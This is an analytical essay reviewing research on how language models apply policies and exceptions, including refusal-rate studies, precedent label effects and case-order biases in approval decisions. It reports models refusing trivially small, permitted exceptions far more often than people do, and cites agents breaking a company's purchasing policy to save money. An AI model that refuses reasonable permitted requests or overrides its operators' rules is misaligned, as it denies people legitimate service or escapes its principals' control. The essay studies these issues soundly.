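| Policy | Request | People who granted the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than $10 for flour | Flour costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
| Stop at a red light | Someone has fainted up ahead | 83.3% |
| Food stamps today only for monthly incomes up to $150 | Income is $151 | 79.1% |
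| Deliver pizza within 10 miles | Customer lives 10.01 miles away | 59.6% |
| Deliver pizza within 10 miles | Customer lives 25 miles away | 9.4% |

With only 50 answers per version, these figures are rough. The true share of people who would deliver 10.01 miles away could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 73%, so it may not be a majority.

The models refused almost every time in many of the 60 versions. OpenAI's models, taken together, refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, Anthropic's Claude models in 58, Meta's Llama models in 55 and Google's Gemini models in 48. These counts partly reflect how often the researchers ran each model, since OpenAI's models gave over 2,000 answers per version and the Claude models 30. A better measure is the average distance between a model's refusal rate and people's, which was 42.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 37.4 for Gemini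 2.5 Flash.

All 60 requests break the policy, so the experiment has no positive control and can't by itself distinguish a model that follows the rules from one that refuses everything. The models probably did apply the policies, because their stated reasons cite them, and the models that Chun and Elkins tested usually responded correctly when a credit score crossed the limit.

### A step at ten miles

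The difference between people and models is clearest in the pizza scenario. A strict rule-follower would approve every order from customers up to 10 miles away and none from farther away. People approved about 60% of orders just past the limit, and the share fell to 9% at 25 miles.

A slope can reflect consistent judgment, even though it means people treat two customers outside the radius differently. The shop presumably limits deliveries because long trips tie up drivers and the pizza gets cold. These problems are hardly worse at 10.01 miles than at 10, but much worse at 25. Someone who applies the rule's purpose consistently will therefore approve the order at 10.01 miles and refuse the one at 25.

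The slope is also compatible with every participant having a sharp cutoff. Suppose each person approves an order when the cost of the trip, *c*(*d*), is below a personal limit *b*, which differs from person to person. The share who approve at distance *d* is then the share whose *b* is greater than *c*(*d*), and this share falls gradually as the distance grows. The experiment cannot show whether participants had different firm cutoffs or were individually undecided, because each of them saw only one distance.

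A model run many times at temperature 0, by contrast, is a single decision-maker that gives nearly the same answer each time. Its answers would tend to form a step even if it reasoned about the purpose of the rule, though the step might come at 12 miles instead of 10. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* also reports less variety among one model's answers than among people's. The location of a model's step is therefore more informative than its steepness. The models' steps were mostly at the limit itself, since they refused even the smallest violations.

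The human curves in the published charts are also smoother than the raw answers. The researchers first ordered the six levels by how serious they expected people to find them, but people's answers did not always follow that order, so the researchers rearranged the levels to make human refusals always fall from one level to the next. In the pizza scenario, this ranks 15 miles as a more serious violation than 20, which must be chance. The rearrangement doesn't affect the comparison at any single level, but it weakens the criticism that Claude's refusal rate for shirt returns fell and then rose. The rearranged shirt scale runs from "ripped in half" through "folded" and "torn" to "fraying", and a sensible decision-maker could easily rank those differently.

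Stating the policy's purpose would better test whether people or models respond to it. If the shop explained that its insurance covers drivers only within 10 miles, someone who follows the purpose should refuse at 10.01 miles, so refusals should jump at the limit rather than rise gradually with distance.

### What prompting changed

DiSorbo and colleagues first tried to make the models more flexible by adding one sentence to the prompt, which told the model to decide by its duties, by the consequences or by what a virtuous person would do. This made little difference. GPT-4o refused to buy the flour for $10.01 under all three instructions and only changed its reasons. Its answer based on consequences was that the extra cent might upset the friend, while the one based on virtue called the purchase "a minor breach of integrity".

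The researchers also told GPT-4o mini to reason step by step about the policy and the possible exception before answering. The average gap between its refusal rates and people's fell from 45.3 points to 40.6. The number of versions with a statistically significant difference fell from 60 to 51, but the researchers ran each version only 10 times with step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 times without it, so the smaller sample may explain some of that drop. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini were also strict.

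### Training on people's answers and reasons

The third method was fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of examples. The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each on participants' answers to one scenario. Some copies received only "yes" or "no", while others also received the participant's explanation, which brought the average training answer to about 18 words. The table gives the average distance from people's refusal rates in percentage points.

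| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers, same scenario | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations, same scenario | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Explanations worked much better than bare answers for GPT-4o, even though it received only 50 explanations per scenario, compared with 303 bare answers. DiSorbo and colleagues conclude in their abstract that explanations were critical. The Gemini results don't support that conclusion, because Gemini did somewhat better with bare answers. DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that a larger number of bare answers can make up for the missing explanations, but GPT-4o received just as many as Gemini and improved much less. The difference more likely comes from the models or from the companies' training services. OpenAI's service also rejected the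 training data for many scenarios, so the GPT-4o results cover only four or five of the ten.

The results on other scenarios are the most interesting, because the models could not have memorised the answers. A model that had learned from people's decisions about flour also became more flexible about loans and deliveries. If people's refusal rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a model that refused at random half the time would be 25 points away from them on average. GPT-4o, at 23.6 points, was only slightly better than that, while Gemini, at 15.8, was clearly better. Both had still learned something about severity, because their match with people became worse when the researchers shuffled the six levels. Shuffling would not affect the match for a model that refused at random.

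Matching a crowd's refusal rate is also a strange goal for a single system. The human rate reflects disagreement between people, but a model that matched it exactly on the 10.01-mile delivery would randomly approve about six orders in ten and refuse the rest. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this randomness. At that setting, the models trained on bare answers refused 54.2% of requests (GPT-4o) and 61.7% (Gemini), so they were still much more lenient than untrained models. But each had its own fixed cutoffs, which may not be where most people would put them.

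A company should also want to know whether the new leniency extends to limits that nearly everyone would want a machine to enforce exactly, such as the maximum dose of a drug. The researchers did not test the trained models on such limits. All ten scenarios involve policies that many people would bend.

### Evidence from 2026

The study's newest models date from 2025, so its refusal rates apply to an earlier generation. Research from 2026 suggests that models are still strict in some settings but can also be too lax.

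*PolicyBank* (2026) studies cases where a written policy differs from what its author needed. In these cases, standard agents treat the written version as fixed and fail systematically, and existing methods for learning from past tasks reached almost zero accuracy. The paper's system uses developer feedback to refine its reading of the policy, and it closed up to 82% of the gap to a human reference. This remedy differs from training a model to be lenient because a person who knows what the policy is for corrects the agent's reading, and the correction then applies to every later customer.

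Strictness can also affect how a model helps people who face a rule. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse to help users evade rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. It scores separately whether the user could act on the answer and whether the model considered that the rule might not deserve obedience. DiSorbo and colleagues also collected explanations, but their refusal rate counts only the yes-or-no decision, so a model that weighed the case and still refused scores the same as one that never considered an exception.

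Other agents break rules they should keep. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents violate a company's certified-vendor purchasing policy when doing so would save the company money. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores about 72% on following company policies, with errors both on requests it should have blocked and on requests it should have carried out. None of these studies repeats the ten scenarios, so we can't tell from them whether a current model would buy the flour. They do make it doubtful that models are simply too strict, since an agent may refuse a customer over a small excess and then ignore a purchasing rule that gets in the way of its task.

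### The case for strict application

Strict limits are appealing partly because people can predict the result. A customer who lives 11 miles from the shop can look at a map and order somewhere else. Under a strict limit, equal cases also get equal treatment. If welfare counsellors decided as the participants did, about four in five would give food stamps today to a family one dollar over the income limit, but the same family could wait up to 45 days if it saw one of the others.

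Exceptions are also easy to exploit. The shirt shop may have no way to check whether a shirt arrived torn. If its model grants an exception to everyone who says so, customers who tore their own shirts will learn what to write. A soft-hearted clerk affects only the customers she serves, but one model may answer every customer of a large chain, and a successful excuse can spread quickly online.

Small exceptions also tend to move the limit. If 10.01 miles is close enough to 10, then 10.02 is close enough to 10.01, and the shop soon has a radius that nobody chose. In his defence of rule-based decisions, described earlier, Schauer accepts some bad outcomes to avoid reopening every case. A shop that sets a ten-mile radius has presumably accepted that some people live just outside it.

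### The case for exceptions

No policy can cover every situation. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party must do in every possible case, and no real contract is complete. The shirt policy was probably meant to stop customers from returning clothes they had worn or damaged. Its author may never have thought about a shirt that was torn before it arrived, and refusing that return makes the customer pay for someone else's mistake. One participant wrote, "The shirt was damaged in shipping, business is liable". An exception may be more predictable here than applying the policy strictly, since most customers expect a shop to take back goods that arrive damaged.

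This argument is strong for the torn shirt and for the driver who runs an empty red light to help someone who has fainted. It is weaker for the pizza, because every numerical limit leaves some people just outside it, and whoever set the limit must have known that. In the scenario about a late essay, the professor has told the class that there will be no exceptions, so an oversight can't justify one. An exception there has to be justified by how small the violation is compared with the harm from enforcing the policy. That is a good reason to spend an extra cent on a friend's flour, because she can easily forgive it. It is a weaker reason for a welfare counsellor to ignore an income limit, because the counsellor is spending public money that someone else has set conditions on.

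DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people, and that professionals may follow policy more closely than the laypeople in their study. Both points seem to apply to their welfare, lending and admissions scenarios, where the majority view of 50 members of the public is a poor standard for how a model should behave. It is a much better standard for the flour and shirt scenarios. The earlier dispute about formalist judges is similar, but a judge has legal authority to interpret the law, while a service agent has only the authority its company gives it.

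### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic released in January 2026 and uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They reserve firm rules mainly for situations where errors would have severe consequences, where a model's judgment may be unreliable, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. They also worry that training on a rigid rule could generalize, making a model care more about protecting itself than about helping the person it is talking to.

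Under their guidance, Claude should defer more when an instruction comes from an operator, meaning a company that builds a product on the model. Claude should generally follow even an unusual instruction if there is "plausibly a legitimate business reason" for it. If the operator failed to anticipate a situation, Claude should do what the operator would most plausibly want. In a real conflict between operator and customer, it should side with the operator unless that would seriously harm the customer or someone else. Claude should therefore probably refuse the 10.01-mile delivery, since the radius is clear and has an obvious business reason. It has more room to accept the torn shirt, because the shop probably didn't foresee that case.

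OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models should use good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to what people intend. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage that warns against a model that follows instructions only literally and against one that "privately decides" what somebody really wants.

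Some of the new examples closely resemble the experiment. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a model that books a business trip within an agreed $4,000 budget must never exceed it, even if doing so would serve the user. But a user who has asked the model to stop impulsive orders of sweets can order cupcakes for a child's class without being questioned, because that doesn't conflict with the purpose of the request. A model that is trying to get a $150 flight-change fee waived, and learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

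These examples leave the hardest cases open. As thezvi complains, many of them have answers that several considerations already support, so they do little to guide a model when the considerations conflict. The documents also describe intended behavior, and OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

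Participants and models in the experiment had to answer yes or no, although both companies' guidance often allows asking first, and most people in the shop would phone their friend about the flour. When GPT-4o reasoned about consequences, it refused to buy the flour but recommended telling the friend about the price, and this was scored as an ordinary refusal. A rerun on current models should let them ask or pass the case to a person. It should also record how often they do so, because a model that consults someone about every small price difference would not be much more useful than one that always refuses.

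## Past decisions shown beside a new request

A model may see a record of the exceptions a shop has made. Some systems search for similar past cases before each decision and place them in the prompt beside the policy, so that customers in the same position get the same answer. A past case contains both facts and a recorded decision, and either could influence the model. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. In close calls, the recorded decisions moved the new decision towards them, while the facts moved it in the opposite direction. The title calls the past cases precedents, although a refund desk's past decisions are not binding.

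### Three marks on a Steam refund

One request concerns Steam, Valve's online game shop. A customer bought a survival game nine days ago and has played it for three hours. An update has since removed the online co-op mode that the shop page advertised. According to Steam Support's *Common Refund Questions*, Valve refunds games within 14 days of purchase if they have been played for less than two hours, and will "take a look at" requests outside those limits. The policy combines a rule with a standard. This customer has exceeded the playtime limit, so the answer depends on discretion.

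The researchers gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a paraphrase of the policy, the request and three past cases. Each past case was a near-copy of the request with a change that counted against a refund. One customer wanted money back for in-game currency, which the policy excludes. Another had been banned for cheating in the game, and the third had bought the game 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours. The model decided the request six times in each condition.

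| Past cases in the prompt | Approvals |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 6 |
| Three, marked DENY | 0 of 6 |
| The same three, marked APPROVE | 6 of 6 |
| The same three, with no recorded decision | 0 of 6 |

In one of the six approvals, the model's explanation cited the lost co-op mode as a valid ground for a discretionary refund, "as in similar past cases". This reasoning is understandable, since it is hard to see why a desk that refunded a customer after 120 hours of play should refuse one after three. But the policy rules out refunds for in-game currency and for banned players, so at least two of the three recorded approvals were plainly mistakes, as the facts shown beside them made clear. The prompt included an instruction to decide by applying the written criteria to the verified facts, but no guidance on how much weight to give past cases.

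### The label effect and the facts contrast

The main experiment used 65 requests under nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, Apple and the American tax authority. For each request, one researcher wrote six near-copies, three that the policy supported approving and three that it supported denying. In the approvable copies of the Steam request, the customer had played for 40 to 90 minutes. The model saw three past cases of the same kind, all marked APPROVE, all marked DENY or all unmarked. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request in each of the six combinations, with 390 decisions each.

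| Marks on the past cases | Past cases with approvable facts | Past cases with deniable facts |
|---|---|---|
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |

The *label effect* is the approval rate with APPROVE marks minus the rate with DENY marks, averaged over the two columns:

L = ½ [(44.1 − 5.6) + (73.6 − 28.7)] = +41.7 points

The *facts contrast* is the difference between the columns when the past cases have no marks:

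F = 33.1 − 59.2 = −26.1 points

Yao and colleagues give −26.2 because they calculated it before rounding. The 95% intervals are +31.3 to +52.0 points for the label effect and −40.0 to −12.8 points for the facts contrast.

A simpler experiment that only swapped approvable cases marked APPROVE for deniable cases marked DENY would have shown approval falling from 44.1% to 28.7%. The difference is only about 15 points because two much larger effects partly cancel, and the simpler experiment could not have separated them.

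Wrong marks influenced DeepSeek about as much as correct ones. Compared with unmarked cases, correct APPROVE marks raised the approval rate by 11.0 points and correct DENY marks lowered it by 30.5. Wrong APPROVE marks raised it by 14.4 points and wrong DENY marks lowered it by 27.5. The average change was about 21 points for both correct and wrong marks, so DeepSeek apparently didn't discount recorded decisions that contradicted the policy. The direction of the mark mattered more than its accuracy, since DENY marks lowered approval by 29 points on average and APPROVE marks raised it by only 13.

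Even an archive without errors made DeepSeek stricter. It approved 55.1% of the requests when it saw no past cases, more than in either of the two conditions where the marks match the facts. A company that added an accurate archive for consistency could therefore refuse more of its doubtful requests.

### Results for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5

The researchers repeated the main experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They also ran DeepSeek, Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on 34 requests under the policies of six invented organisations, which could not have been in any model's training data. The table shows each effect in points, with its 95% interval.

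| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label effect, public policies | +41.7 (31.3 to 52.0) | +32.7 (22.2 to 41.9) | Not tested |
| Label effect, invented policies | +53.7 (40.7 to 66.7) | +31.2 (18.4 to 44.6) | +30.9 (16.9 to 45.7) |
| Facts contrast, public policies | −26.2 (−40.0 to −12.8) | −21.0 (−35.4 to −9.5) | Not tested |

The label effect therefore appears in models from three companies, and the facts contrast appears in models from two. A further run with DeepSeek on the invented policies presented the past cases in three formats: as a user's message, as the model's own message or as a database search result. The facts contrast ranged from −28 to −32 points across the formats, and the label effect stayed above 40 points in all three.

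DeepSeek answered without a chain of thought in most of these experiments. When the researchers let it think first, with a budget of 16,000 tokens, its label effect on the invented policies was 37.5 points, compared with 55.1 in a matching run without thinking, so most of the effect remained. The smaller effect doesn't establish that reasoning made the model more resistant, because thinking also reduced its approval rate when no past cases were shown from 54.4% to 25.0%, and many of the requests may no longer have been close calls.

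### Past cases copied from a different request

Near-copies are an extreme kind of past case. A real search might return a complaint about the same product or just another complaint under the same policy. To test the second case, the researchers gave each request the near-copies of a different request, called its donor, under the same policy. They ran this condition and the original one together, so the results are directly comparable.

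| | Near-copies of the request | Near-copies of the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Label effect | +42.7 (31.5 to 53.4) | +9.0 (0.0 to 16.5) |
| Facts contrast | −29.0 (−42.8 to −15.2) | −22.3 (−34.8 to −9.3) |

The label effect was almost four fifths smaller after the donor's cases, so DeepSeek was probably not just repeating a word it had seen three times. If it were, it should have repeated APPROVE and DENY about as readily after those cases. The model seems to give a past decision more weight when the case resembles the new one, as someone trying to treat like cases alike would. But the two sets of cases also involved different rules, so similarity may not be the only reason.

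The facts contrast hardly changed, and the experiment did not detect a difference between the two conditions. Showing less similar past cases therefore partly protects against wrong marks, but apparently not against the influence of the facts.

### Close calls and clear-cut requests

All these figures describe requests the researchers chose as close calls. They wrote 310 candidates under the public policies, had DeepSeek decide each four times without past cases, and kept the 65 that it approved once, twice or three times. This filter is rough, because a request that the model approves only 10% of the time still has about a one in three chance of being kept (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.34). The Steam request, which the model approved in one of six later runs, may be an example. The main comparisons use fresh runs, so the filter doesn't create the effects, but their size applies only to requests like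 these.

To test whether the marks also affect clearer requests, the researchers showed a donor's past cases beside 72 requests from outside the selection. The label effect was +4.0 points (interval 0.3 to 7.8), which narrowly missed their preset criterion, compared with +11.5 points for the selected requests in the same test. They also grouped all the requests by how DeepSeek decided them without past cases. The effect was −0.3 points on the 44 that DeepSeek always denied and +9.8 points on the 51 it always approved, although the interval for the latter includes zero.

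These results are less reassuring than they look, because a donor's past cases have a small label effect even on close calls, and the researchers did not test near-copies on requests that DeepSeek always decided the same way. The nearest evidence comes from GPT-5.6 Luna, which saw requests selected for DeepSeek and was often much less divided about them. The marks on near-copies still moved Luna's approval rate by 27.2 points on the 45 requests it decided identically in all six runs without past cases, compared with 45.0 points on the other 20. A model can therefore decide a request the same way every time without past cases and still change its decision when near-copies in the archive are marked the other way.

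Past cases with correct marks can also help. The researchers wrote 24 requests that required one step of arithmetic, such as counting days across the end of a month. DeepSeek decided 79.9% of them correctly when they were shown alone, 93.8% when they were shown beside correctly marked cases of the same type, and 81.2% when the marks were wrong. The difference between correct and wrong marks was not statistically significant. If it is real, the correct marks may have worked as examples of how to apply the rule, while the wrong ones removed that benefit but did little other harm.

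### What the request lacks, or a higher bar

The facts contrast is the stranger of the two effects, because approvable past cases made the model less willing to approve the new request. These cases account for most of the contrast. Compared with a database search that returned nothing, unmarked approvable near-copies lowered approval by 22.3 points, while deniable ones raised it by 6.7 points, an increase the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

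One explanation, which Yao and colleagues call discriminative inference, is that the approvable cases show the model what the request lacks. After reading about three customers who had played for less than two hours, the model may focus more on the three hours this customer has played. That could be a sensible way to use past cases, because playtime is relevant and a model that had overlooked it would decide better after the reminder.

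The other explanation is a contrast bias, in which an ordinary request looks weak because it follows excellent ones, just as an average essay may get a lower mark after three brilliant ones. This would happen even if the strong cases gave no information about the request's weaknesses. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) found a similar effect when models scored documents for relevance, as several gave lower scores after highly relevant documents.

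The push can't be only a correction of overlooked facts, because it also moved DeepSeek away from the human answer on requests that people approved. A correction should mainly affect requests that deserve denial. To test this, the researchers asked three people to judge 40 of the requests from the written policy, without seeing any past cases or knowing the purpose of the comparison. They reached a consensus to approve 19 and deny 20, and found too little information in one. The facts contrast was −24.6 points on the requests they approved and −23.3 on those they denied. The difference between the two groups, −1.2 points, is less precise. Its interval runs from −25.2 to +23.5, so the contrast could be considerably stronger in either group.

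This finding is consistent with both explanations. A model may correctly notice that the request exceeds the two-hour limit but give that fact too much weight, although the policy allows a discretionary refund. It would then deny requests that people approve, as it would if it applied a stricter standard for approval.

To separate the explanations, we need approvable past cases that reveal nothing missing from the request. The donor's cases mostly failed this test. For 52 of the 65 requests, every approvable case from the donor relied on a rule that also made one of the request's own near-copies approvable. For another nine, some of the donor's approvable cases did. For the remaining four, none did, but four requests are too few to draw a conclusion.

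A better test would use refunds for in-game items, which Valve also grants if the items are unused and were bought in its own games within the previous 48 hours. Three such refunds would all be clearly approvable but would not draw attention to how long anyone had played. If they still made the model less willing to refund the co-op game, the likely cause would be a raised bar for approval. If they had no effect, that would favour discriminative inference, although a contrast bias might also weaken when the cases have little in common.

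A smaller experiment tested whether the push also occurs without a search of past cases. In each conversation, DeepSeek decided three clear-cut cases, either all approvable or all deniable, and then one of 32 close calls. It decided all 768 clear-cut cases correctly, which serves as a positive control. It approved the close calls 9.4 percentage points less often after approvable cases than after deniable ones, but the interval, −26.8 to +5.4, includes zero.

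The model's own replies stayed in the conversation, so the earlier cases contained both facts and decisions, whose effects would have opposed each other. Adding the donor experiment's label effect of +9.0 to its facts contrast of −22.3 gives a rough expected effect of about −13 points, well within the small test's interval. That test is therefore compatible with the same two effects, but also with no effect.

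### Checking the archive before using it

A company that wants to keep its archive could check the recorded decisions first. Yao and colleagues tested this with a store of 468 past cases under the invented policies. They reversed some of the recorded decisions and used a keyword search to select three cases for each of the 34 requests. In some conditions, they used a second model call to decide each past case again from its facts, then replaced the stored decision with the new one.

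The table shows how many points DeepSeek's decisions moved toward the wrong marks, compared with its decisions when the marks were correct. A quarter of the marks were wrong. The researchers placed them on random cases in one version and on the cases that the search ranked highest in the other.

| What DeepSeek saw | Random errors | Errors in top-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stored marks | +18.3 | +40.2 |
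| Stored marks, with an instruction to work out each past decision again | +10.8 | +39.2 |
| Stored marks, majority of four decisions | +17.6 | +43.1 |
| Facts only | +2.9 | +16.7 |
| New marks from DeepSeek | −2.0 | +4.9 |
| New marks from Claude Haiku 5.5 | +3.9 | +9.8 |
| No past cases | +7.8 | +18.6 |

Taking a majority of four decisions didn't help. Repetition averages out sampling noise, but a wrong past decision pushes all four new decisions the same way. Telling the model to check the past decisions itself also made almost no difference when the errors were in the most similar cases. Deciding the past cases again in a separate call worked much better.

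In the last row, the model sees no past cases, so it can't copy a wrong mark. Its decisions still differ from those it made when shown correct marks, because it has lost the influence of those marks too. The measure therefore treats the decisions made when shown correct marks as the ideal, even though close calls under a policy may have no single correct answer.

These favourable figures also come from an analysis that the researchers added to their original plan. They had aimed to cut a different score by at least 70%, but the four checking methods they tried cut it by only 31% to 50%. That score included the checker's own mistakes, which also affect an archive with no wrong marks. In such an archive, decisions made with and without a check differed in 22% to 30% of cases, compared with 15% when the decision was simply repeated. DeepSeek also had an advantage as a checker because it had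 already decided most of the stored cases consistently.

If a model replaces every recorded decision with its own reading of the policy, the archive also no longer shows how the company's staff have used their discretion. The model's decisions will then be consistent with each other, but perhaps not with how the company treated earlier customers.

### When consistency is a reason

Whether a model should follow past decisions depends on how much the stated rule leaves open. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a similar question in *EUIPO v Puma* (2018). The sportswear company Puma had opposed another firm's application to register a leaping cat as a trade mark for machines. In three recent decisions, the EU's trade mark office had found that Puma's own marks were well known. The office's appeal board found otherwise without discussing those decisions, saying only that they did not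 bind it.

The court agreed that earlier decisions don't automatically bind the office. But equal treatment and good administration require the office to consider "with especial care" whether it should decide the same way, and to explain why if it doesn't. These duties apply only as far as the law allows. According to a case note on Mondaq, a legal news site, when the regulation leaves the office no discretion, it alone determines whether the office's decision is lawful.

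The same distinction applies to the refund desk. If Steam has often refunded players who lost an advertised feature after three hours of play, the next such player has a fair claim to a refund, because that history shows how the company uses the discretion its policy allows. A past refund to a player with a cheating ban gives another banned player no such claim, because the policy already decides those cases. By this test, part of the label effect may be legitimate. The clearer failure is that correct and wrong marks have equal influence, since a careful decision-maker would notice when a past decision conflicted with the policy.

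In some tasks, past decisions are the best available evidence of the right answer. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had models moderate comments for three Reddit communities and rate the offensiveness of posts for two groups of people. A model that worked from similar past decisions matched the group's own judgments better than one that worked from written guidelines, by 21 to 33 points in four of the five groups. The model first had to judge whether each past case applied to the new one. Chen and Zhang assume that the past decisions are reliable, which is reasonable when the aim is to reproduce a community's unwritten norms, but much less so when the decisions may contain errors, such as a clerk's misreading of a 14-day limit.

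A bare mark also omits the reasons that make a past decision useful in law. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes how judges' reasons guide whoever decides the next case. If the record read "Denied because of a cheating ban", the refund desk would know that the refusal has no bearing on a customer without a ban, but with only DENY it has to guess. Yao and colleagues tested only bare marks, so it remains unknown whether recorded reasons would help models ignore past decisions that don't apply.

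### How an error spreads

Wrong marks cause more errors when a system stores its own decisions. Suppose that every new request is a near-copy of the last, that the model sees the three latest decisions, and that each mark contributes a third of DeepSeek's average label effect. One wrong approval then adds about 0.14 wrong approvals at each of the next three requests, or 0.42 in all. These cause further errors, for a total of about 0.7 (0.42 + 0.42² + …), so the errors that follow an average mistake would eventually stop. With a label effect near 100 points, as in the Steam example, each error would cause about one more on average, and this would continue indefinitely.

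Experiments on other tasks show that such accumulation can outweigh the benefits of experience. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that agents tend to repeat the output of a stored task when the new one is very similar. One agent, which used the older model GPT-4o mini to answer questions about hospital records, benefited from storing new results only when they were reliably checked. It was right 16.9% of the time with a fixed memory of 100 correct examples, 13.0% when it also stored everything it did, and 38.9% when it stored only results that matched the correct answer.

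Deleting a mistaken past decision may not remove its influence on later ones. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) studied agents that infer general rules from their past work and store them. A faulty rule can lead to faulty actions, and the agent may later infer the same rule again from the record of those actions. The study found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account but don't prove it. On a benchmark of science tasks, adding stored rules to the raw records reduced one model's success rate from 20.0% to 7.2% but raised another's from 51.7% to 56.3%. A refund desk that finds a wrongly recorded approval should also review later decisions the model made with that case in its prompt, because those decisions may now be shown as past cases beside new requests.

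## The order in which cases are decided

A model that handles a queue of refund requests in one conversation can be influenced by earlier cases, even if nobody archives them, because those requests and its own replies remain in its input. Companies run models this way partly to save money, since the policy then has to be included only once for many cases. Case order is an irrelevant cue, as a hardship story is, but it comes from the company rather than the customer.

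In *assimilation*, a new decision moves towards the earlier ones, so a decision-maker who has just refused five customers is more likely to refuse the sixth. *Contrast* can make an ordinary request look weak after excellent ones, or make a request that is four days late seem more reasonable after one that was 60 days late. *Anchoring* is a pull towards a number seen earlier, such as another reviewer's score. Assimilation and contrast can partly cancel each other out, as they did with past cases retrieved from a database, so both may be present even when an experiment shows no overall effect of order.

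Case order affects people's decisions too. Liu cites a meta-analysis of asylum decisions in which approving one applicant made approval of the next less likely and led to mistaken refusals. Liu attributes this to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes is due to end. A contrast effect, in which a case looks weaker after a strong one, would produce the same pattern, because approved cases tend to be strong.

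### Histories of mostly "yes" or mostly "no"

*AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"; Temkit, 2026) asked 12 models whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy, with 21 test items for each question. The models judged every item ten times alone and ten times after each of several conversation histories. Each history contained 5 to 50 earlier judgments, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly divided. The experiment produced 84,088 responses.

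Temkit's bias score is the share of answers that match the history's majority, minus the share that match it when the model judges the item alone. For evenly divided histories, the score uses "no" in place of the majority answer. The average score was −0.054, or −0.17 when divided by the standard deviation of the scores (Cohen's *d*), which is a small effect. Temkit reads this as a pull towards the earlier answers, and towards "no" in particular. But under the paper's formula, a negative score after a mostly "no" history means the model said "no" less often than when it judged the item alone. The table converts the scores into changes in "yes" answers.

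| Earlier answers | Bias score | Change in "yes" answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 |
| Evenly divided | −0.101 | +10.1 |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 |

Every kind of history made the models answer "yes" more often, and mostly negative histories had the largest effect. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected the comment "This company is terrible and their CEO should be ashamed" in all ten runs when it judged the comment alone, but approved it in all ten after a mostly negative history. The 6-point difference between the top and bottom rows is therefore better evidence of contrast than of assimilation.

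The general rise in "yes" answers may not be a bias. Temkit filled the histories with correct judgments and coded "yes" as the right answer for 14 of the 21 items on each topic, including seven ambiguous ones for which either answer was defensible. The models moved towards the coded answer by 5.5 points when most judgments in the history matched it, and by 11.6 points when most were the opposite. They may have used the earlier judgments as examples of how to apply a vague standard such as "production-ready". Such examples seem to have helped GPT-4.1 Nano, since it gave "yes" an average probability of only 13% when it judged the code items alone.

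History had a larger effect where the model was uncertain. Cohen's *d* was −0.36 for items on which a model's ten answers without a history were most evenly divided, and −0.15 for items on which all ten agreed. Models often give consistent answers to items that look ambiguous to a person. In 79% of comparisons involving items Temkit had labelled ambiguous, the model's answers without a history were unanimous.

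Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between a model's uncertainty about an item and the size of the shift, regardless of direction. Sampling noise explains part of this. If a model answers "yes" half the time, two sets of ten runs will differ by about 18 percentage points on average even when nothing changes. The comparison of Cohen's *d*, which keeps the direction of each shift, is more trustworthy.

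Five earlier judgments shifted answers about as much as fifty. In a test on code, Temkit replaced the earlier judgments with simple factual questions, such as the capital of France. The shift fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the effect therefore came from the earlier judgments rather than the length of the conversation.

### Twenty-one items from best to worst

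The histories in the main experiment were artificial, so Temkit also had three small models build up their own by judging all 21 items on a topic in one conversation. In the fixed order, seven clearly good items came first, followed by seven ambiguous ones and seven clearly bad ones. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% at about the point where the clearly bad items began. Temkit describes this as a self-reinforcing bias in the main text, but acknowledges in an appendix that this order confounds an item's position with its quality.

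A judge with no memory would produce the same rise. If it accepted every good item, accepted each ambiguous one half the time and rejected every bad one, the rank correlation between position and the share of "no" answers would be 0.94. Temkit reports 0.86, so the correlation is not evidence that earlier answers influenced later ones.

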